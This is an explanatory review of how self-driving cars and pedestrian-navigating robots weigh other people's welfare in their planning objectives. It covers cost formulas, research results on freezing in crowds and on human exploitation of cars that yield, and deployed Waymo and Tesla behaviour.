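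Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that the balance in the cost function does not shift as more people appear. But the planner adds this average to costs for slow progress and discomfort, which it does not divide. A danger $r$ to one cyclist adds $r/2$ to the average when there are two road users and $r/20$ when there are twenty. Based on this score alone, the planner would accept ten times as much danger to the cyclist to save the same amount of time, just because more people are around. The score for the greatest possible harm doesn't shrink this way, and the planner exceeds its limit on acceptable risk only if it has no alternative.

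A plain sum of the welfare of everyone the plan affects seems a better default. If it makes the car too cautious in crowds, designers can lower λ, which at least makes the trade-off explicit.

### A commuter's seconds and a cyclist's fear

All these formulas need everyone's costs on a common scale. For injuries, this is feasible. Geisslinger and colleagues use American crash records to estimate the probability of a serious injury from the masses and speeds involved, the angle and the area of impact. In a collision between $A$ and $B$, they estimate the change in $A$'s speed as

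$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}},$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one relative to the other. If an 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 95% of $v_{\text{rel}}$ and the car's by 5%.

Fear is harder to measure. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower car may not feel safe. The paper's planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's, allowing for how uncertain that person is about the car's next move. In one simulated merge, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict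 it well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger one. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) likewise extends the side-effects approach to some of the ways a robot changes what people know or believe.

None of this determines how much delay should count as much as a given amount of fear. Alamdari and colleagues call the difference in scales a classic philosophical problem and accept that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. Designers could rescale each person's costs to run from 0 to 1, but if a driver could lose at most two seconds, that delay would then count as much as a cyclist being hit.

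Designers could also ask people how long they would wait to avoid a close pass. Suppose a cyclist would wait up to 20 seconds to avoid having a car squeeze past. If squeezing past saves four commuters 6 seconds each, the sum favours it by 24 seconds to 20. If a more nervous cyclist answered 30, the sum would favour staying behind. A formula that protects the worst-off person favours staying behind in both cases, so it is less sensitive to the exact answer. The comparison still assumes a second is worth the same to everyone. Pricing everything in money would be worse, because rich people can pay more to save a second, so the car would give way to them more readily.

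### Does the passenger have a special claim?

A taxi driver works for the passenger, and few people expect the driver to give every stranger's hurry the same weight as the passenger's. A robotaxi's passenger can claim similar priority. But bystanders get nothing from the trip and never agreed to it, and pedestrians and cyclists have no car body to protect them. These considerations support giving some priority to the passenger's time, but much less to the passenger's safety.

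Commercial pressure may favour the passenger. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study which found that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them no matter who else is harmed. Manufacturers then have a reason to shift risk onto others.

A car may be able to treat other road users more fairly without adding much risk for its passengers. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios with a planner that minimised the car's own risk, other people's risk, or both. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, counting both raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only other people's risk gave the highest total risk, because the car put itself in so much danger. The percentages are only a rough guide to real roads, because the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and the simulated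 traffic did not react to the car.

Even a rule that requires everyone's agreement can favour the passengers of automated cars. In Buckman, Pierson and colleagues' *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences*, a central computer lets cars through an intersection in order of arrival, swapping two neighbours in the queue only if both gain according to their SVO formulas. With every driver at 45°, the average wait fell from 5.25 to 4.07 seconds. But human drivers don't announce where they are going, so the computer has to reserve the whole intersection for them. Swaps therefore tended to move automated cars forward and make human drivers wait longer.

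The formula counts these human drivers as better off because, at 45°, a driver "gains" whenever the pair's total wait falls. It thus treats a driver's concern for others as compensation for the driver's own delay, so it can make more considerate drivers wait longer.

### People the planner leaves out

In October 2021, GBH's *Self driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood confusing residents* reported that Waymo's cars were converging on a dead end on 15th Avenue at all hours. Jennifer King, who lived there, told a local television station that up to 50 came on some days. Another neighbour said the visits had gone on for six to eight weeks or more, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. The cars carried human drivers as a precaution, but neighbours seldom saw passengers. Waymo said, according to Government Technology, that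 signs restricting traffic on a nearby street forced the cars to make a U-turn, and that they were obeying the rules of the road.

Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You* quotes a magazine article by Max Chafkin in which self-driving cars turn around in King's driveway, and the first one wakes her at 2 a.m. A planner that sums costs over the road users it detects would not include someone asleep indoors, so no value of λ would have helped her.

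Adding King to the planner's list might not have helped either. According to the blog post, a single car turning in a driveway bothers nobody much, and the trouble came from so many cars doing it. Suppose fifty cars need to turn each day, $n$ turns in the driveway do King $n^2$ units of harm, and turning elsewhere is a loss of 30 units for each car. The first turn adds 1 unit to King's harm and the sixteenth adds 31, so from the sixteenth onwards the cars should turn elsewhere. But if each car plans as though its turn were the first of the day, all fifty use the driveway. King then loses 2,500 units, while the total loss from sending all fifty elsewhere would have been 1,500.

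To avoid this, the cars need a shared count of how often they have used each spot. Educated Guesswork calls it puzzling that Waymo, which can observe its whole fleet, did not seem to limit repeated turns this way. According to Chafkin, King's complaints to the company changed nothing for weeks, and the turns stopped soon after a television crew filmed them.

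## Does the same approach work for robots that move among pedestrians?

Robots that share corridors and pavements with people plan their movements much as a self-driving car does, and designers can add terms for people's welfare to the objective in the same way. But a pedestrian's preferences are harder to specify than a driver's. Most drivers on a highway want to hold their speed and stay in their lane, while pedestrians have no lanes, stop to talk and change their minds about where they are going. Designers have therefore mostly penalised things the robot can easily measure, such as how close it comes to someone.

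### Penalties for closeness and for the wrong side

Many of these penalties use distances from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into an intimate zone (closer than 0.45 metres), a personal zone (up to 1.2 metres), a social zone (up to 3.6 metres) and a public zone beyond that. Others use a shorter limit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot to cross a simulated crowd with the reward

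$$R_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d_t < 0 \text{ (a collision)} \\ -0.1 + d_t/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d_t < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the robot has reached its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d_t$ is the smallest gap, in metres, between the robot and any person during the time step. A collision costs the robot 0.25, passing someone at 10 centimetres costs 0.05, and passing at 20 centimetres or more is free.

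This formula accounts for the robot's effects on people only through $d_t$, so the penalty is a proxy for their welfare. If someone stops a metre away to let the robot pass, they lose time, but the robot incurs no penalty. It also incurs none if someone keeps the gap at 30 centimetres by jumping aside, even though the robot did nothing to avoid them. Yet it does incur a penalty if a curious person walks up to it and is happy to be there.

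Another common term concerns which side people pass each other on. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is hard to specify exactly how people avoid each other but easy to specify what breaks the custom. So they penalise passing on the wrong side instead of rewarding passing on the correct one. To teach a robot to keep right, they subtract a fixed amount from its reward whenever an oncoming person is 1 to 4 metres ahead of it and up to 2 metres to its right. They use similar zones for overtaking and crossing.

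Shrinking the zones by 30% increased the training needed from about 700 episodes to 1,250, but had no major effect on the final behaviour, because a robot that has learned the custom stays out of the zones anyway. Without the penalty, the simulated robots still developed a custom, but not a human one. Two robots of equal size passed on the right, while two of different sizes and speeds passed on the left.

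Keeping to the customary side helps people predict the robot, which probably benefits them. But this penalty also depends only on positions and movements. In an empty hall, someone approaching on the robot's right may not care which side it passes on.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings become too complex, existing planners classify every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Uncertain forecasts contribute, since the places where people might go can together cover the whole floor. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that even a robot with exact forecasts of everyone's path could freeze, because a dense crowd may leave no free path unless somebody makes room.

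A heavier distance penalty makes freezing more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is waiting beside a wall, out of everyone's way. Going through the next gap in the crowd would take 2 seconds and leave 0.2 metres of clearance on each side. The penalty for going is λ times the shortfall from 0.5 metres of clearance times the number of seconds, or λ × 0.3 × 2 = 0.6λ. The penalty for waiting is 1 per second, which adds up to 6 because the robot plans 6 seconds ahead. The robot goes if λ is below 10. If λ is above 10, it waits, and it will keep waiting each time it plans again for as long as the crowd stays just as dense.

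Now suppose the planner predicts that the people on either side will each step 0.15 metres away from the robot. The clearance rises to 0.35 metres, the penalty for going is only 0.3λ, and the robot goes whenever λ is below 20. If the planner predicts that they will each move 0.3 metres, the robot goes whatever the value of λ.

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) builds this expectation into the forecast by treating navigation in a crowd as a joint decision. For the robot's path $f^R$ and person $i$'s path $f^i$, it proposes the factor

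$$\psi(f^R, f^i) = \prod_{\tau=1}^{T}\Big(1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\left(f^R(\tau) - f^i(\tau)\right)^2}\Big),$$

which is zero if the two are ever in the same place at the same time, and close to 1 if they stay well apart. The constant γ sets how far apart is enough. The planner looks for the most probable combination of everybody's paths, given where each is heading and how flexible they are, with this factor ruling out combinations in which they collide. In the best combination, the robot and the people usually each give way a little. The robot then carries out its own part.

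In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues completed 488 runs among real people with a planner of this kind and concluded that a robot needs a model of cooperation to be both safe and efficient in a dense crowd. *Frozone* (2020) instead steers the robot away from zones where it is likely to freeze and get in people's way. This reduces freezing, but according to the paper, a robot cannot avoid it altogether without human cooperation.

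People may not cooperate, however. In their 2018 simulations, Chen and colleagues also tested ORCA, an older method that assumes each party will do its share to avoid a collision. A robot using ORCA never hit the simulated people when they could see it, but it collided with someone in 57% of 500 tests when they could not. Even people who notice a robot differ in how far they will move. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) points out that planners typically don't model this, so they may plan for someone on crutches to make as much room as a teenager.

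A distance penalty also doesn't account for the inconvenience to people who yield to the robot. In the invented example, the robot started moving because two people stepped aside, but its objective doesn't count the effort they made. Similarly, a car may cut in because it correctly predicts that the driver behind will brake. Modeling how people yield makes the robot more useful, but it also makes it more important to include their inconvenience in the objective.

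### Penalising the disturbance itself

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, trained an indoor robot to let people walk as they would have walked anyway. A learned model predicts the path of the nearest moving pedestrian twice. One prediction, $\hat h$, assumes that the robot follows its plan, and the other, $\hat h^{gw}$, assumes that it stops where it is to give way. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two paths over the next eight steps:

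$$J_{cp} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(\hat h^{gw}_{t+i} - \hat h_{t+i}\big)^2.$$

The formula compares where the person is with where they would otherwise be at the same moment, so it counts delays as well as detours. If someone would have walked 1.2 metres by a given step but has to wait for the robot, that step adds 1.44 (1.2 squared) to the sum, however far away the robot is.

The baseline here is a stationary robot, and using an absent robot instead can lead to the opposite behaviour. Suppose a robot is standing in the middle of a corridor and a person would have to swerve 0.6 metres around it. If the robot moves aside, the person can walk straight on, but the disturbance penalty goes up because their path now differs by 0.6 metres from the baseline. With a robot-absent baseline, moving aside would lower the penalty. Hirose and colleagues mention that baseline as a possible extension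 and chose the stationary robot for simplicity.

The robot's objective also includes a penalty for entering people's personal space, which Hirose and colleagues set at 0.45 metres. The disturbance penalty alone would miss a robot that brushes past someone who keeps walking steadily. The team compared three versions of the robot in 15 real trips each:

| Social penalties | Training data | Trips completed | Collisions with people | Time in personal space |
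|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Many close encounters | 12 | 20 | 85.2 s |
| Both | Fewer close encounters | 10 | 8 | 84.9 s |
| Both | Many close encounters | 15 | 1 | 57.6 s |

Seventeen people who walked around the robots also rated the last version best on all four questions. The team always added the disturbance penalty and the older personal-space penalty together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

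The middle row shows how much the training data matter. The robot in that row had both penalties but fewer encounters to learn from. It spent as long in people's personal space as the robot with no social penalties, and it completed fewer trips. To collect data with more encounters, the team had to send out a robot whose objective encouraged it to approach people.

### A car and a crossing pedestrian

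Crosato and colleagues used a reward closer to what a pedestrian wants. In their simulation, the pedestrian's reward is proportional to their speed towards the far pavement, and it counts only while they are crossing in front of the car. It shrinks when the car is very near, because a car that stops right beside someone may frighten them. The SVO angle sets the weight of the pedestrian's reward relative to the car's own.

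The team trained ten cars, using two learning algorithms at each of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. At 0°, the car accelerated so that the pedestrian had to wait. At 80°, where the pedestrian's reward counts 5.7 times as much as the car's own, the car slowed down early to let the pedestrian start crossing. The average minimum distance between car and pedestrian increased with the angle.

None of the cars hit the pedestrian in 1,000 test episodes, or in another 1,000 in which the pedestrian walked out without regard to the car. In one example from the second set, even a selfish car (0°) stopped, though it drove on when the pedestrian was paying attention. This difference gives pedestrians a reason to stop paying attention.

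At first, even cars with angles close to 90° drove aggressively. The simulated pedestrian was so cautious that the cars learned to drive through without learning that braking would earn them the pedestrian's reward. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian who always crossed for the first half of training.

The formula also weakens the penalty for hitting a pedestrian as the car becomes more altruistic. The collision penalty of 100 is part of the car's own reward, so the formula multiplies it by the cosine of the angle. At 80° the penalty is only about 17. At 90°, when the car is fully altruistic, it would be zero, and the car would lose only the reward it missed because the pedestrian was no longer walking. The team stopped at 80° and saw no collisions. A designer could avoid the problem by keeping the collision penalty outside the weighted sum.

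### Do people agree with the scores?

Researchers use many of the same quantities, such as distance and time in personal space, to score how considerate a robot is. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven such scores with people's opinions. Seventy people watched overhead animations of 24 real robot runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. Average distance to the nearest person and time in the intimate zone were among the scores that matched the ratings best. "Social work", a more elaborate score that adds up the forces by which simulated pedestrians repel each other, did not match them well, and no score matched the smoothness ratings well.

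The team also sorted the runs into two groups, once by their scores and once by their ratings. When they used all eleven scores, the two groupings agreed no better than chance (−0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best subset of scores reached 0.54, but the team had tried 2,047 subsets on only 24 runs, so some were bound to fit well by luck.

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, had far more material: 4,402 rated trajectories, most of them simulated. They also trained a neural network to predict the ratings. On 211 trajectories that they had kept out of the training, the rank correlations with people's ratings were:

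| Score | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.42 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m of a person | −0.25 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.28 |
| Neural network trained on ratings | 0.68 |

All the simple scores correlate with the ratings in the expected direction, but none matches them nearly as well as the neural network does. The wider zone also matches the ratings less well than the narrow one. If that holds generally, enlarging the zone that a robot must stay out of makes the robot more likely to freeze without making the zone a better measure of what people mind.

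Part of the neural network's advantage may come from having the robot's task as an input, since the raters were also told the task. The network allows a closer pass from a robot looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire than from one carrying samples of a deadly virus, whereas a fixed distance penalty is the same for both. But the network's lead may be somewhat overstated, because the team kept only the 22 raters who were reasonably consistent with themselves and with one another.

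Someone watching from above also can't be startled by a robot. In *RESONATE*, a benchmark with real people, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants walk around a robot and then rate it. They compared eight controllers in eight situations, with five runs of each combination. Two of the controllers were DWA, which picks the best of the velocities the robot can reach next, and MPPI, which compares many random trajectories. The team tested both with and without a penalty on social work. Here are the results for two of the situations, a narrow turn with a person coming out and a room with three people in it:

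| Situation | Controller | Average distance to nearest person | Runs completed | Overall rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow turn | DWA | 0.36 m | 5 of 5 | 2.70 |
| | DWA with social penalty | 0.83 m | 1 of 5 | 2.38 |
| | MPPI | 0.50 m | 3 of 5 | 3.85 |
| | MPPI with social penalty | 0.52 m | 5 of 5 | 3.80 |
| Room | DWA | 0.25 m | 5 of 5 | 2.30 |
| | DWA with social penalty | 0.53 m | 5 of 5 | 3.70 |
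| | MPPI | 0.27 m | 3 of 5 | 2.83 |
| | MPPI with social penalty | 0.32 m | 4 of 5 | 2.78 |

In the narrow turn, DWA with the penalty kept the greatest distance of all eight controllers and got the lowest rating. It failed because it stopped in the middle of the corner, where it was most in the way, just as the person appeared. In the room, the same controller again kept more than twice as far from people as plain DWA, and this time people liked it much better. People seem to like a robot to keep its distance when there is space for it to do so.

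The same penalty did not make MPPI stop in the corner, because MPPI tends to move around people instead. Across the seven situations in which people walked normally, adding the penalty raised MPPI's overall rating by 0.25 to 1.05 points in four and lowered it by less than 0.1 in the other three. Trepella and colleagues treat such differences as tendencies because they had only five runs per combination. Their participants were all aged 20 to 40, and most had some familiarity with robots, so people who are frail or have never encountered a robot may well want more room.

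## Do people take advantage of a robot that gives way?

A robot with a welfare term gives way more often than a selfish one, and people who notice this may start to rely on it. Game theorists describe contests of this kind with a game called Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that a human driver and a robot car want the same gap, and each can either go or yield. With invented costs:

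| | Robot goes | Robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| Human goes | 100 each (a crash) | human 0, robot 4 |
| Human yields | human 4, robot 0 | 2 each |

When both yield, each loses a little time while they work out who goes first. If the robot goes, the human should yield, because losing 4 is better than crashing. But the human should go if the robot will yield, since the human loses nothing by going and 2 by yielding. A driver who is sure the robot will yield should therefore take the gap every time.

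A welfare term can make a driver certain that the robot will yield. If the driver goes, the robot yields at any weight λ on the driver's welfare, to avoid a crash. If the driver yields, the robot's total is 4 for going and 2 + 2λ for yielding, so it goes when λ is below 1 and yields when λ is above 1. With λ above 1, the robot yields whatever the driver does, and a driver who used to let it through no longer has a reason to. Other payoffs would move the threshold, but a high enough weight changes the driver's behaviour as well as the robot's.

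A planner that predicts only a few seconds ahead cannot account for this. Each time the car yields, drivers learn a little more about how it behaves, but the resulting delays come in later encounters, often when those drivers meet other cars running the same software.

Apart from the crash, every outcome in the table has a total loss of 4, so a robot that always yields doesn't leave the pair worse off, but its passenger waits every time. The loss is larger when other people wait too. If three cars are queuing behind the robot and each also loses 4 when the robot yields, the total loss is 16, but the driver still gains by going.

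Drivers can take advantage of a selfish robot too, because any car that avoids collisions will brake once a driver has visibly committed to the gap. A robot with a high λ also yields to drivers who would have waited.

### Exploitation in laboratory games

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games for small sums of money, knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same game. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 and leaving the first with nothing. The team designed the Reciprocity game so that the last player must decide whether to return an unmistakable favour.

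| Game | Decisions | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 150 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last decision) | 100 | 43% | 22% |

People took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more, and distrust doesn't explain this. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner. People also weren't simply trying to beat a machine. In the stag hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating, and the difference between human and AI partners in that game was not statistically significant. In the Reciprocity game, people who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

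The Chicken result is the most relevant to a contested gap, but it is one of the weaker ones. The team used one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. When they repeated the game with 214 people and described the AI differently, more people cooperated. They attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The Trust result held up better when it was repeated with 422 people.

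Their version of Chicken also gives players much less reason to yield than real drivers have. A player who cooperates alone gets 20 points, and if neither cooperates both get nothing, so a "crash" leaves a player only 20 points, or 40 cents, worse off than yielding. Someone who only wants points should cooperate only if the other player refuses more than 60% of the time. In the table for the contested gap, the human should yield if there is more than about a 2% chance that the robot will go.

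The willingness to exploit machines also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with the AI and 66% with a human, a ten-point difference that was not statistically significant. The difference among Americans was 41 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants treated humans and the AI almost the same. Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

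The paper concludes that the phenomenon is absent in Japan, but this is a little too strong because a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. The difference between the countries is better supported (p = 0.008 for the two games combined). People might therefore exploit a car that gives way more in Los Angeles than in Tokyo, although neither game involved driving and the team did not test Chicken in Japan.

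In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 study, warns that automated cars will cause traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them merge. The experiments did not include a passenger who would suffer from this. In some of the repeats, the AI earned money for an institution, but Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that this is different from benefiting a particular person. Their results may therefore apply better to an empty robotaxi than to an occupied one, if other drivers can tell the difference.

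### Pedestrians, simulators and real streets

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to crosswalks. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver runs some risk that the driver is distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. Automated cars are risk-averse by design, so according to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the model, pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. The cars then lose time in cities, which may slow their adoption. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050.

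Pedestrians can take advantage of a car in this way even if its objective has no welfare term and it is designed only to avoid hitting them. The effects are not all bad, since according to the model, cities may also shift towards neighbourhoods built around walking. If pedestrians have had to wait too long for cars until now, some of what looks like exploitation is a fairer way to share the street.

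The argument assumes that pedestrians can recognise an automated car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that they may not recognise one while such cars are rare, and so may keep waiting to cross. Waymo's robotaxis are easy to spot by their sensors, but a privately owned car with driver assistance looks much like any other.

Driving simulators give mixed results. The Transport Research Laboratory, a British research organisation, says it tested sixty participants, and two news reports on the research had nearly opposite headlines. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles* (2017) reported that most drivers overtook and pulled out as usual, judging by what seemed safe. *Driverless cars make human motorists take more chances* reported that some drivers pulled into smaller gaps at junctions when more of the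 other cars were automated. These reports can both be true, since one describes most drivers and the other describes some. A robotaxi meets many drivers in a day, so it could lose a lot of time even if only a small minority barge in.

Unni, Weber and colleagues had participants in a driving simulator choose whether to merge in front of human-driven or highly automated cars. Under time pressure, participants accepted gaps in front of the automated cars significantly more often. The researchers conclude that drivers exploit the cars' technical advantages and defensive programming. But if automated cars do react faster, merging in front of them is also safer, so drivers could choose to do so without wanting to take advantage. Participants also faced no risk of injury in the simulator, so they may have accepted gaps they would refuse on a real road.

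On real streets, some people exploit driverless cars' caution. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people who stand in front of Waymos or taunt them, knowing that the software will not let the car move with a person so close. In January, a man punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes and shouted at its three passengers for giving money to a robot. The company's support staff told them to stay inside, and the car drove off when the man stepped far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another passenger's car. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because the car's cameras were recording.

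These attacks exploit a safety rule, and lowering λ would not prevent them. They also don't show how often ordinary drivers take a gap from a Waymo that they would have left for a human driver.

A robot that gives way can also be hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. One driver seems to have rammed a Waymo on purpose, after cutting it off and making it stop. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, so six crashes are very few, and human drivers also get hit from behind when they yield.

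### Can a robot discourage bullying?

One way to discourage exploitation is to make the robot less predictable. In the table for the contested gap, a robot that goes at random slightly more than 2% of the time gives a well-informed driver a reason to yield every time. But the threat works only if the robot really does go, even when the driver does too. If one driver in a hundred takes the gap anyway, the two crash in about one contest in 5,000. A large fleet might have 5,000 contests in a day. If the robot instead brakes at the last moment whenever the driver keeps coming, nobody crashes, but drivers who learn this have no reason to yield.

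A lower weight gives people less opportunity to take advantage of the robot. With λ below 1, the robot in the table goes whenever it predicts that the human will yield, and still brakes for a human who doesn't. It no longer offers the gap to people who would have yielded, though a determined driver can still take it. The risk of exploitation is therefore a consideration in choosing λ, along with how considerate human drivers are. The robot could also keep a high weight but apply it only where the other person has the right of way, so that people get no extra consideration for barging in.

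Karpus and colleagues raise the possibility of disguising machines as humans, which for cars would mean hiding that they are automated. But they warn that people who can't tell machines from humans may start to treat humans worse as well.

A robot can also reciprocate, cooperating with people who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game about a one-lane bridge. A participant and an automated car approached from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car started closer in half of the 20 rounds each participant played.

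In the control group, the car always backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge out of turn. In the other group, it also backed off, but honked, and then punished the participant in the next round. To plan the punishment, it maximised its own reward on the assumption that the participant would choose a best response, subject to a cap θ on what the participant could earn:

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \le \theta.$$

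Here $\pi_A$ is the car's policy, $M(\pi_A)$ is the participant's best response to it, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the car's and the participant's expected rewards. The method takes its name from Stackelberg games in economics, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

Without the cap, this is the same kind of leader-and-follower planning that lets a self-interested car cut in, assuming others will brake. The car in this game would take advantage of the participant by always crossing first, even when the participant had the right of way. The harshest punishment would be to block the participant for ever. Cooper and colleagues chose a cap of 2 cents, which made the car creep onto the bridge and hold the participant up for 18 seconds, honking throughout. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

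| | Always cautious | Punishes bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied the car at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied it again | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |

The difference in repeat bullying is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). Almost everyone tried bullying, so the punishment did not prevent the first attempt, but nearly half of those who tried it stopped after one round. One participant in the control group wrote that the other car was "completely submissive". The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn, although comments in the exit survey pointed mainly to the delay.

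Each participant met the same car 20 times in a row. On a road, a driver who bullies one car will probably meet a different one next. To retaliate against the right person, a company's cars would have to recognise vehicles and share a record of who had cut them off, which few people would welcome.

Punishment also has drawbacks that the game left out or kept small. Every two seconds on the bridge cost the car a cent too, and on a real road everyone queuing behind either vehicle would lose the same 18 seconds. The car would also be deliberately blocking a driver who has just shown they are willing to force their way through. Cooper and colleagues set the cap partly to rule out unsafe punishments such as crashing on purpose, but they leave how the method would fit with a real car's safety features to future work.

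A planner with a welfare term also wouldn't choose to punish anyone. Over a horizon of seconds, blocking a driver leaves both the robot and the driver worse off, so any positive λ makes blocking score worse. The benefit comes only in later encounters, if the driver has learned to behave better. Designers would have to add punishment as a separate mode, as Cooper and colleagues did, or make the objective cover many encounters.

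### How deployed vehicles drive

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had to make its cars drive more assertively to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. According to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars now hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake sooner, and people have seen them make illegal U-turns and roll through stop signs. SFist adds that they are still very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians are around. Ludwick's stated concern was that passive cars disrupt traffic, not that people exploit them, so the change isn't evidence that bullying had become a problem.

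Tesla lets the person in the driver's seat choose how its driver-assistance system drives. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, describes five speed profiles:

| Profile | Behaviour according to the manual |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
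| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

The car also uses speed limits, the speed of other vehicles, navigation data and past data from other Teslas. Owners used to be able to set a maximum speed. According to release notes quoted in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025), the control for that setting now changes the profile instead, and more assertive profiles have higher top speeds. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has indicated that the old setting will not return. He said the company is trying to fit the car's driving to the driver's own preferences. Owners complain that the profiles change with software updates, and that Standard is sometimes too fast and Mad Max sometimes drives below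 the limit.

People outside the car have no say in the profile, although it affects how often a Tesla changes lanes in front of them. The driver is at least legally responsible for the result. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes how police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and rejected the driver's excuse that the system was in control. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels and found that it broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the American road-safety regulator is reviewing a petition which claims that Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 Robotaxis speeds in active school zones, but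 has not yet decided whether to investigate.

These accounts reveal little about either company's objective. Waymo states only a general aim, and Tesla's manual lists inputs and describes driving styles. In these accounts, neither company says how much weight its software gives to another driver's delay or discomfort, or confirms that it gives any. A Tesla in Standard that matches the flow of traffic may do so because its software gives weight to the drivers behind, because its passenger dislikes being overtaken, or because it learned from people who drive that way.

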